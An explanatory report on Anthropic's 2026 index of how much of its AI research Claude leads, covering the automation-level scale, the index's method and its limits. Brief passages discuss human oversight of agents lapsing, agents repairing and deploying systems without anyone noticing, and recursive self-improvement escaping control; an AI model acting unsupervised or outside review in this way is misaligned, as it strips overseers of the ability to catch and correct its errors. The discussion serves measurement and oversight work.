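# How much AI research and development is done by AI: Anthropic's autonomy figures and what they show

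## What AI research and development consists of, and what it means to automate part of it

Anthropic, an AI company, reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. None of that work was fully autonomous.

AI research and development is the engineering and research involved in building a new AI model, from preparing data and writing training code to choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Little of this work is visible outside the companies that do it, and readers need to know what it involves to understand what a percentage of it means. Huamani explained in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), a report for the Associated Press, that an AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

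### How a developer builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its training has two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict huge amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and the training process reinforces whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

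Both stages need data, which people collect, filter and increasingly generate with other models. They also need training code, and infrastructure that spreads the computation over many chips and recovers when some machines fail. During a big training run, someone has to watch for signs of trouble and step in. Someone also has to write and maintain the software for evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has improved or has begun to misbehave.

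Developers find out by experiment what should go into the main training run. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of filtering data, writes the code for it, tests it on a small model and compares the result with earlier ones. Ideas that keep working at larger scale go into the main run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on how the company's own researchers use AI, describes much the same process and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

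There are several ways to divide this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is more detailed, with more than sixty tasks grouped into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). Economists use O\*NET, a database of American occupations, to track automation, but Epoch AI found it far too coarse for tracking the automation of AI R&D. For the occupation closest to an AI researcher, the first task O\*NET lists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI engineer does.

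### From a specified task to the choice of a goal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with company data up to May 2026, divides AI research and development into two broad categories. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

Tasks in both categories vary in difficulty, so the essay also sorts them into levels modeled on how the company assigns work to its own staff. New employees carry out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems to work on, for example by choosing what the team should build next quarter.

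One incident from the essay shows an AI model doing work from the middle of the ladder. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer supplied the goal, which was obvious in this case, and gave Claude some text, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude found the method. It tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

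By Anthropic's account this is roughly how far Claude had climbed by the spring of 2026. In engineering it could take an underspecified problem and work out a solution. In research it could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remained in choosing goals, in both categories. OpenAI's description of its own models is similar. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. (An agent is an AI model that acts in steps with tools, for instance by running code, where a plain chatbot only answers.)

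In its essay, Anthropic considers the objection that people have kept the part of research that matters. It replies that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right but incomplete. The same essay describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, which implies that judgment is needed throughout a project. Handing over the execution of experiments therefore still leaves many decisions to make, some of them in the middle of tasks that look routine.

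Partial automation means that models do some tasks, or parts of tasks, while people still do or direct the rest. It covers a wide range. In 2023 Anthropic's staff copied short snippets out of a chatbot. They later moved to agents that edit whole files, and then to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. As models do more, Chan and colleagues expect people to move toward checking that experiments have been designed and run correctly, which was a much smaller task when the same people had written the code. Models also take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises AI's share of the work without reducing the work people do. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

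### Capability, share, intervention and speed

Public discussion of AI-built AI tends to conflate four quantities: what a model can do in a test, how much of the real work it does, how much human intervention that work needs, and how much faster progress becomes.

Capability is the easiest of them to measure, so it has the most numbers. On one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved near-perfect scores fifteen months later. But benchmark tasks are selected and tidied. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has ambiguous objectives, takes longer, and requires coordination across projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that benchmark designers favor tasks they can grade easily, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on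 benchmarks. They instead tested the models on their own organization's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two leading models scored 65% on average.

Share is the part of the actual work that AI does, and it depends on the unit used to measure that work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Agents therefore did about 86% of the combined hours, while Anthropic put the work that Claude led at 26% for the same month. The two figures cover different parts of the company, but they differ mainly because an hour of agent time counts the same whether the agent is leading a project or rerunning a failed test for someone who is.

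A model can do a large share of the work and still often need human intervention, meaning that a person corrects, redirects, approves or takes over what the model is doing. OpenAI looked at tasks that its agents had completed successfully over the preceding six months and that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half had involved at least one intervention. A falling rate of intervention could mean that the agents have improved or that people have stopped checking their work. Chan and colleagues list giving instructions to coding agents without supervising them among the ways in which human oversight could shrink.

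The speed of progress is the measure furthest from what usage logs record. A research speedup is how many times faster a developer's models improve because of AI assistance, and it depends on computing power as well as labor. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the change to AI. Neither this estimate nor the 26% figure can be calculated from the other.

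A hypothetical example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a team of ten researchers has agents write all its code, but the researchers still choose every experiment. Their model scores close to the maximum on coding tests. The agents' share of the code is 100%. If coding used to take half of the team's hours, the agents' share of the work is about 50%. Their share of the decisions about what to try is zero. The team could therefore be accurately described as fully, half or not at all automated, depending on which share is used. Suppose also that someone has to correct the agents on one task in five. These figures don't determine how much faster the team works. If the team used to wait for code and has spare chips, it can now run about twice as many experiments a week. If its chips were already fully used, it runs as many as before and gains only to the extent that the researchers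 use the time they save to choose better experiments.

In practice, automating part of a job may not free up the time it used to take. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck on what agents produce at Anthropic, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The amount of code produced is also a poor measure of research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not amount to eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa nonetheless infers, on assumptions that some colleagues at METR reject, that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces.

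### Recursive self-improvement, and why people want to see it coming

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones, without needing people to drive the process. Anthropic sets the threshold at a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. A company whose models led every task would not meet this threshold if people still supervised and corrected the models' work on each one.

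People usually want to know how near full automation of AI research is because it could change the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI notes that many experts expect it to speed up progress massively, which is often called an intelligence explosion, though Chan and colleagues caution that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organizations could dampen the effect. Waiting for full automation before paying attention would be a mistake, because progress could accelerate substantially well before then. METR (2026) criticized a risk report that Anthropic issued in February for, among other things, leaving out this possibility.

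The other worry is control. Present models occasionally act in ways their developers did not intend, and Anthropic fears that these faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Safety research might not keep up because, as Chan and colleagues observe, safety is harder to measure than capability and so perhaps harder to accelerate. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It is still pursuing an automated researcher, with a target date of March 2028, partly on the grounds that such a system could also work on safety.

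Governments and the public have a stake in these questions but very little information about them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which contains its automation figures, argues that people need more information as the world considers slowing frontier development. Chan and colleagues list some of the decisions that depend on such data, including what companies should have to report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research.

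### The kinds of measurement

Researchers and companies have so far tried five ways of measuring how much AI research and development is automated. Rated task lists divide the work into tasks and score how far AI has taken over each. Epoch AI did this for sixty-odd tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Usage records show what agents did, for how long and with how many corrections, and OpenAI has used such records to sort its agents' output by type of research activity. In staff surveys, researchers estimate how much more they get done with AI. The median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Controlled tests give a model a fixed problem under fixed conditions, such as making a small training program run faster, so that successive models and skilled people can be compared on the same task. Capability trends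 track one measure across generations of models. The best known is the length of the software tasks they can complete, which by Anthropic's account has been doubling about every four months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for the last approach. Each of the other approaches misses some things too, and Chan and colleagues, who propose fourteen metrics, recommend reading them together. For example, a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes research decisions would be much more alarming if defects in AI-written work were rising too.

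## The scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy

Anthropic's automation index is a list of tasks rated on a scale that Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in June 2026. The scale was part of their proposal to catalog everything that AI research and development consists of. Their essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter for more informal and opinionated pieces. They called the catalog a first attempt and asked readers to correct it.

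### A catalog of AI research tasks

Their model was O\*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors and which covers about 1,000 occupations. O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview* says it contains more than 19,000 task statements, which link to over 2,000 detailed work activities and, through those, to 41 general ones. It needs constant upkeep. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that the maintainers updated 218 occupations for release 30.0. For 78 of them they added or revised ratings of the tasks' importance, relevance and frequency, and for 30 they added or revised emerging tasks.

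Denain, Kwon and Ho want something similar for AI research because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Some project the growth of computing power and then must guess how much of it an automated researcher would need. Others project the length of the tasks that models can complete, but the benchmarks behind that trend cover only some of what researchers do. With a full list of tasks, a forecaster could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. Surveys could ask researchers how much AI helps them with each task, and companies could sort their usage logs by the same tasks, which would make their reports easier to compare.

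The three built their list of categories, subcategories and tasks from published research and brainstorming. The category for running things, for instance, divides into monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the models that serve users reliable. They decided against organizing the list by stage of training because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times and others would not have fitted anywhere.

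They split a task if AI would plausibly take over parts of it at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely where the work depends on research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will do at them.

Keeping the catalog current would mean adding missing tasks, removing overlaps and rating everything again as models improve. Even with these updates, some tasks may become obsolete, because AI systems with other ways of sharing information may never need a memo of key takeaways. The essay also concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways very unlike current human research. The ratings could then stay flat while the important work happened outside the catalog.

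### The six levels

Epoch AI's essay numbers its ratings from 0 to 5. Anthropic writes them as AL0 to AL5, for automation level.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing of value | All the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally helps with a lookup, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree | Drive most of the task and review everything |
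| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for Anthropic's 26% figure, since only work at AL4 or above counts toward it. Anthropic acknowledges that the distinction is subjective, as 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Epoch AI also describes its own ratings as quite subjective.

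The top of the scale is also somewhat ambiguous. Epoch AI's wording for level 5 allows "little or no human involvement". IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the index, describes AL5 as needing no human intervention. A task that AI finishes alone except for a ten-second sign-off could be a 5 under the first wording and a 4 under the second. A company that reports no work at AL5 may therefore have a lot of work just short of it.

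Anthropic's example of AL4, which 吕 relays, is the repair of a data pipeline, the software that collects and processes data on a schedule. The pipeline breaks overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, and writes and tests a fix. It deals with any new problems that turn up, then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer supervises, checks the work and makes the final decision.

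At AL3, as Epoch AI defines it, an engineer dealing with the same failure sees the alert in the morning, reads the logs with Claude's help and settles on the most likely cause. Claude then writes the fix that the engineer describes. If the rerun fails again, this time because some records have an unexpected format, the engineer decides whether to convert or drop them, gives Claude a new instruction, and deploys the result when it works.

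At AL5, an agent notices the failure without needing a report from anyone, diagnoses it, decides what to do about the odd records, deploys the fix and restarts the pipeline. The engineer may read about it later or never hear of it.

Claude could write every line of the new code in all three versions, so a count of AI-written code wouldn't distinguish them. The versions differ in who makes the decisions. At AL4, the model takes over diagnosing the fault and handling surprises. It takes over noticing the fault and deciding to deploy the fix only at AL5.

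### From ratings to a share

A rating describes one task. To turn many ratings into a percentage, someone has to decide how much each task counts. Give each task *i* a rating rᵢ and a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. The share of work at or above level *k* is then

S(k) = Σ wᵢ, summed over every task with rᵢ ≥ k.

The formula's result depends heavily on the weights. In a hypothetical example, a team's work consists of five tasks. The hours are how long each task took before the team began using AI, and the importance weights are the team leader's judgment of how much each task contributes to a better model.

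| Task | Rating | Staff hours per week | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | AL2 | 10 | 40% |
| Writing experiment code | AL4 | 40 | 20% |
| Monitoring training runs | AL4 | 20 | 10% |
| Interpreting results | AL3 | 20 | 25% |
| Cleaning data | AL4 | 10 | 5% |

AI leads three of the five tasks, so with equal weights the share at AL4 or above is 60%. Those three tasks took 70 of the team's 100 hours, so the share by staff hours is 70%. By importance it is only 35%, because the team leader puts most of the weight on choosing experiments and interpreting results. The share at AL3 or above is 80% by number of tasks, 90% by hours and 60% by importance.

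Equal weights make the share depend on how finely someone has divided the list. If the team splits "writing experiment code" into three tasks, all at AL4, the share by number rises from 60% to 71% (five tasks out of seven) even though the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI's extra detail on matters of taste would tend to lower an equally weighted share, assuming AI does less of that work.

Weighting tasks by staff hours avoids this problem, but automation changes the hours. Suppose the three tasks that AI leads now take people 17.5 hours instead of 70, while the other two still take 30. AI then leads 37% of the work by current hours (17.5 of 47.5), compared with 70% by the old hours. A company that updated its task weights every month could report a falling share while its models took on more. Keeping the old weights prevents that, but the result then describes a job that people no longer do.

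Weighting tasks by importance comes closest to measuring what most readers want to know, but these weights are also the hardest to justify. Anthropic tried a version of this for the wider economy in a January 2026 report for its Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude. It calculated how much of each occupation Claude could perform, weighting tasks by their importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeded at them. This gave a different picture of which jobs AI affects than task coverage alone had. For AI research, the right importance weights also depend on the question. Epoch AI notes that a forecaster worried about an intelligence explosion would need to know which tasks AI has to take over to start one, and nobody has established that.

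### What a level doesn't measure

An AL4 rating doesn't show how good the work was. A mediocre fix that a busy engineer accepts and an excellent one can both be AL4. Quality has to be measured separately, as in the tests that Hong and colleagues ran on Epoch AI's regular work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models on such tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees. This is compatible with the claim that Claude leads a quarter of the work at Anthropic, because a model can lead a task and still fall short of a good employee if the person supervising it makes up for its shortcomings.

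The rating doesn't depend on speed or cost either. An agent that repairs the pipeline in ten minutes for a few dollars gets the same level as one that takes all day and ties up expensive chips. The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes levels that account for both. It defines a fivefold acceleration of labor as AI help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster, given a budget for running the AI equal to total salaries. This measure is more relevant to the pace of progress, but it is much harder to observe than who diagnosed a fault. According to the essay, even a fivefold acceleration of labor need not make research as a whole five times faster.

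A person may also have done the hardest part of a task. Suppose Claude carries out every step of the pipeline repair, but the engineer sees from the results that the same bug has been corrupting data for three nights and that a training run has already used the corrupted data. Noticing this took a minute and mattered more than the rest of the repair, but the task would still be AL4 because Claude did most of it. Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks would help here, because checking whether earlier data is sound could become a separate task with a lower rating, though the rule only works for difficulties that someone has thought to list.

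Economists face the same problem with ordinary jobs. A review for O\*NET, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, warns that measures built narrowly on tasks may overstate AI's effect on occupations, because they ignore parts of job performance such as adapting to changing circumstances. It suggests O\*NET consider up to 16 indices of AI's impact.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

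IT之家 likens the automation levels to those for self-driving cars, which also run from 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the driving levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). People misunderstand them in some of the same ways. Jalopnik, a car magazine, complains in *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* that readers mistake them for a measure of how well a car drives itself.

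However, the two scales place human supervision differently. According to a summary of the driving standard by ANSI, the American standards institute, the driver does part or all of the driving at Levels 0 to 2, while at Levels 3 to 5 the system does all of it when engaged. A person who is expected to pay attention is still driving, according to the explainer *Driving Automation Definitions*. The 2021 revision emphasized this division by calling Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and keeping the term "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5, according to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021).

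By that test, a person is still driving at AL4, because someone has to supervise, correct and approve the AI's work. The closest equivalent among cars is therefore Level 2, where the car steers and brakes while the driver watches. A reader who assumes that AL4 matches Level 4 will greatly overestimate how independent the AI is. On Epoch AI's scale, unsupervised work begins only at AL5.

The last step, from AL4 to AL5, is different in kind from the earlier ones. Suppose an agent repairs 100 pipeline failures a year and gets 95 of them right. At AL4, an engineer who reviews every fix can catch the other five. At AL5, all five bad fixes go live, and later training runs may use the bad data. The agent does almost the same amount of work at both levels, but it has to be far more reliable to be safe to use without a reviewer.

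Supervision can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. If the engineer approves all 100 fixes without reading them, the work is nominally AL4 but close to AL5 in practice. A rater needs records of what the engineer checked to tell the two apart.

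## How Anthropic built its automation index and what it reported

Anthropic published its automation index, officially the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, on September 17, 2026. The company used Epoch AI's levels but drew up its own list of 378 kinds of task from records of its staff's work. IT之家 reports that the company still regards its measurements as a prototype.

The index resembles a consumer price index. Statisticians choose a basket of goods that represents what households buy, then price the same basket every month. Anthropic chose a basket of tasks that represents what its model-building staff do, and gave each kind of task an automation level instead of a price.

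### Drawing up the list

For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20% of the staff in the departments that build its models. A Claude agent then reconstructed each sampled person's week from internal documents and Slack, the company's chat system. This yielded about 15,000 tasks.

For example, a hypothetical engineer who works on evaluations asks in Slack on Monday why a model's score on a coding test fell overnight, and on Tuesday explains there that someone had shortened the time limit. On Wednesday the engineer writes a document proposing a new test, then spends the rest of the week running an old test on three versions of a model and posting a table of the results. The agent might record three tasks from these traces: finding the cause of an unexpected score, designing an evaluation, and running an evaluation on several models.

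Starting from individual weeks picks up the reruns, repairs and small investigations that a manager would probably leave out when describing the team's work. But the agent can only find tasks that leave a written trace. An hour spent thinking about which experiment to run, or a conversation at someone's desk, may not leave one.

One month also covers only a small part of a model's development. Developers start major pretraining runs only occasionally, so July may have included a lot of one phase of the work and little of another. The sampling of staff is less of a concern, because if Anthropic drew a fresh 20% each week, about 59% of the staff in these departments would be included at least once in four weeks.

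Claude then sorted the 15,000 sampled tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. The most specific are the 378 kinds of task, which cover about 40 sampled tasks each on average. The other 164 are broader groups. The engineer's problem with the time limit might belong to a category such as "explaining unexpected evaluation results", within a broader group for evaluations.

### Freezing it

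Once the list was complete, Anthropic froze it, much as a price index tracks a fixed set of goods, so that the index would change only if people and Claude divided some kind of work differently. If half the staff spent a month preparing a product launch, for example, they would need a lot of routine scripting, which Claude handles well. Without a fixed list, the share of work that Claude leads would rise that month and fall afterward, even though nobody had changed how they do any particular task.

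Like fixed weights, the frozen list goes out of date. Suppose that by December Anthropic's engineers spend a third of their time checking agents' work, with only modest help from AI. If such checking was rare in July, it will make up little of the list, and the index will overstate how much of the current job Claude leads. The index could also understate it, if agents take on kinds of work that nobody was doing in July. Statistical offices deal with this by replacing the basket from time to time and calculating the old and new versions side by side for a period, so that they can join the two series. Anthropic would need to do something similar to keep its index useful for more than a year or so.

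The date of the list also affects the earlier readings. Anthropic compares August with February, but it drew up the list in July, so the February figure must be a retrospective estimate, based on what evidence survives of how people did these kinds of work five months earlier. Some of the work on the July list is probably there because Claude had made it easy enough to be worth doing. A list from February would have included less of that work, and the rise to August might then have looked somewhat smaller. Price indices show the same effect, since measured inflation depends on whether the basket of goods comes from the start or the end of the period.

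### Rating each kind of task

For each kind of task, a Claude research agent gathered evidence on how people at Anthropic do the work and how much of it AI does. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge model (one that rates the work or behavior of another model), then assigned a level from AL0 to AL5.

Splitting the job lets one agent search for evidence and another decide what it shows. Both agents are Claude and could misread the same evidence in the same way, so the second agent's judgment is not equivalent to an outside opinion.

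In the example of unexpected evaluation results, the research agent might find thirty Slack threads about scores that looked wrong. The category belongs at AL3 if the engineers usually guessed the cause and had Claude test the guess, and at AL4 if they usually gave Claude the whole question and then checked its answer.

In practice engineers will do both, but the whole category gets a single level. Suppose they handed over the whole question in 40 of 100 cases in June and 60 of 100 in August. A judge that goes by the typical case would move the category from AL3 to AL4. The share that Claude leads would then include all of the category's weight, up from none in June, even though engineers had changed their practice in only 20 of 100 cases.

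The index tracks change unevenly because a category's progress shows up in the share that Claude leads all at once, when the category crosses from AL3 to AL4. If many categories were close to that boundary in the spring of 2026, a moderately better model could have moved many of them across it within a few months. A similar improvement later might raise the figure much less, because the categories still below the boundary would be the harder ones.

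### The results

In August 2026, none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5, about 26% was at AL4, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

| Level | Share of the measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5, autonomous | None |
| AL4, leads | About 26% |
| AL3, collaborates | Between about 64% and 74% |
| AL0 to AL2, assists or less | Less than 10% |

Collaboration between people and AI was by far the most common arrangement. Work that people did with modest or no help from AI had shrunk to less than a tenth of the total.

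If the 378 most detailed categories counted equally, Claude would have led about 98 of them in August and collaborated on at least 242 more. Fewer than 38 would have been at AL2 or below. IT之家 doesn't report how much each category counts, so the real numbers could be quite different.

AL4's share in February was below 1%. Assuming equal weights again, that would be three categories at most. The rise over six months is best described as at least 25 percentage points. A multiple would be misleading because the starting point is so close to zero. The share would have grown 29-fold from 0.9% but 260-fold from 0.1%, although the amount of work that moved to AL4 would be almost the same in both cases.

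Comparing February with August also can't show whether the change was gradual or came in a jump when a stronger model arrived. Other company data suggest that Claude was becoming much easier to delegate to during part of this period. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure also comes from a Claude judge, so it isn't fully independent support, but it measures individual coding sessions rather than whole categories of work, and it moved in the same direction.

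The zero at AL5 means that full autonomy was not the norm for any measured kind of work. Individual jobs within a category may still have run from start to finish without anyone stepping in, just as Claude may have led some jobs in an AL3 category. Anthropic's list could also miss some autonomous work because it starts from what employees do. If an agent notices a fault, repairs it and restarts the system without telling anyone, the repair isn't part of any employee's week. It would enter the sample only if it left a trace in the messages and documents that the research agent used to reconstruct those weeks. This gap will matter more as agents do more work on their own.

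### What "leads" means in the 26%

According to Anthropic's own figures, none of its research runs without people. A person still supervises and approves the work in the 26%. IT之家's Chinese headline makes it easier to misread that figure as the share that runs without people, because its verb for "leads", 主导, can also mean "dominates".

The figure also doesn't mean that Claude makes a quarter of the important decisions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. That would be true only of categories in which the task is to choose a direction. When Claude leads the repair of a data pipeline, it decides how to find and fix the fault, but not what Anthropic trains next. A company could reach 26% through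 debugging, data processing and evaluation runs alone, with people still choosing every experiment.

It also doesn't mean that people have saved a quarter of their time. Suppose a researcher gives Claude an analysis to do at nine in the morning, points out a mistake at eleven, and spends the afternoon verifying the result because a large training run depends on it. The task is at AL4 because Claude did most of it from a high-level request, even though it took most of the researcher's day.

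In most of the other 74%, Claude was doing large parts of the work under close direction. Claude can write all the code for a task that is only at AL3, so the 26% is compatible with Anthropic's report in an earlier essay that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026.

Another claim in that essay is harder to compare with the index. Anthropic wrote that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. This is close to a description of AL4, and if the company's engineers all normally worked this way, a reader might have expected a share well above 26% by August. One explanation is that the essay describes what Claude can do, while the index measures what it usually does. Engineers may still direct work closely when they no longer need to, out of habit or because mistakes can have serious consequences. It's also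 possible that research tasks, where Claude is weaker, carry a lot of weight in the index. A breakdown by type of work would help distinguish these explanations, since the first implies a modest AL4 share even in engineering, and the second implies a high share in engineering and a very low one in research.

### What Anthropic wants the figures to do

Anthropic published the index a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley presents the new measurements as filling in part of Amodei's plan. Anthropic said it aimed to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", and to give society the chance to decide what to do with the information. The same post reports on how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its computing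 power for AI research and development went to safety research in one week of July.

According to IT之家, Anthropic thinks the index can also help show whether automation is still increasing and how far away recursive self-improvement is. It suits the first use better, because a series of readings from a fixed list would show fairly directly whether Claude is taking over more kinds of work. Distance is harder to judge because the levels aren't evenly spaced. Going from 26% to 52% at AL4 may not be as hard as getting from zero to 26%, and AL5 may not follow soon after. People have nonetheless begun to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. For judging distance, the most informative future reading may be the first one above zero at AL5,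 together with the kind of work it applies to. Autonomy in choosing experiments would reveal much more about how soon a model could build its successor than autonomy in rerunning failed tests.

Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of development. It took the August reading while in open competition, with every incentive to let Claude do as much as it usefully could. If an agreement required a person to approve each major step of an experiment, work that Claude had been leading might go back to AL3, lowering the index even as the model's abilities stayed the same or improved. The index would then be a reasonable check on whether a company was keeping people involved, but it would no longer be a good guide to what the company's models could do if the agreement broke down.

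### Other developers and outside checks

According to Wheatley, Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other frontier developers could take the same measurements. Yicai ran a headline saying that OpenAI and other competitors were now under pressure to be transparent.

If other companies did publish such figures, comparing them would be difficult. IT之家 reports that Anthropic itself names two obstacles, the need for a common method and for independent verification. The first is partly a result of how Anthropic designed the index. Its list of categories fits its own work more closely than Epoch AI's shared catalog would, but another company following the same procedure would base its categories on what its own staff do each week, and would probably use its own model as the judge. If both companies then reported 26%, one might have a model that leads most of its coding and little else,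 while the other might have a model that leads a little of every kind of work. Or both might be working in exactly the same way, with a stricter judge at one of them offsetting a list that contains more routine work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of long-run measure in November 2026. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, it was OpenAI's pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it falls as models improve. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a given milestone. Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve.

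A developer can calculate a model's loss without judging who did what, and the result would be the same whether people or agents had designed the training run. The automation index describes how an organization works, so it bears directly on whether people are still involved in building the next model, but it depends on many judgments about messages and documents. Kaplan argues in his article that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he considers loss a useful but flawed tool for that purpose. A developer with that aim might want both measures, because loss could help set a limit on how capable a model may become before safety work catches up, and the index could help show whether people were still directing the work in the meantime.

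Outside verification matters because Anthropic has an interest in the result. A steep rise supports its chief executive's case for slowing down and also advertises Claude's abilities. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organizations in the company and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including those in the September post.

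METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is an early example of such access. It assesses how much AI accelerates Anthropic's research, but it also shows a difficulty that any audit of the index would face. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. To check the 26%, evaluators would need the list of tasks, the evidence behind each rating and the judge model's reasons for it. Much of that material describes Anthropic's unpublished research, so evaluators might be able to confirm the figure without being allowed to show readers how they did it.

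## How far the index can be trusted

Anthropic tested its judge model, Claude, by comparing its ratings with those of the employees whose work it was rating. Employees rated their own areas on the same six levels without seeing the evidence Claude had gathered, so they couldn't defer to it. Claude and the employee chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same work chose the same level only 35% of the time.

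### What agreement can show

The 35% agreement rate suggests a problem with the scale itself. If people who know an area well disagree about its level two times in three, they must either understand the levels differently or have different work in mind, and probably both happen. One engineer may hand whole investigations to Claude while a colleague on the same team directs every step, and each will tend to rate the area by their own habits. An area like this has no single correct level, so even a better judge couldn't find one.

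Claude's higher agreement rate, 59%, doesn't show that its ratings are accurate, because a judge can match people more often than they match each other just by giving the typical answer. Suppose ten employees rate one category, and six choose AL3, two AL2 and two AL4. Of the 45 pairs of employees, 17 match, or 38%. A judge that answers AL3 matches six of the ten, or 60%, and is within one level of all of them. These results are close to Anthropic's, and if every category looked like this one, a judge could get them by answering AL3 each time without reading any evidence. Claude did vary its answers, putting about 26% of the work at AL4, but the agreement rates alone don't show whether it chose the right 26%.

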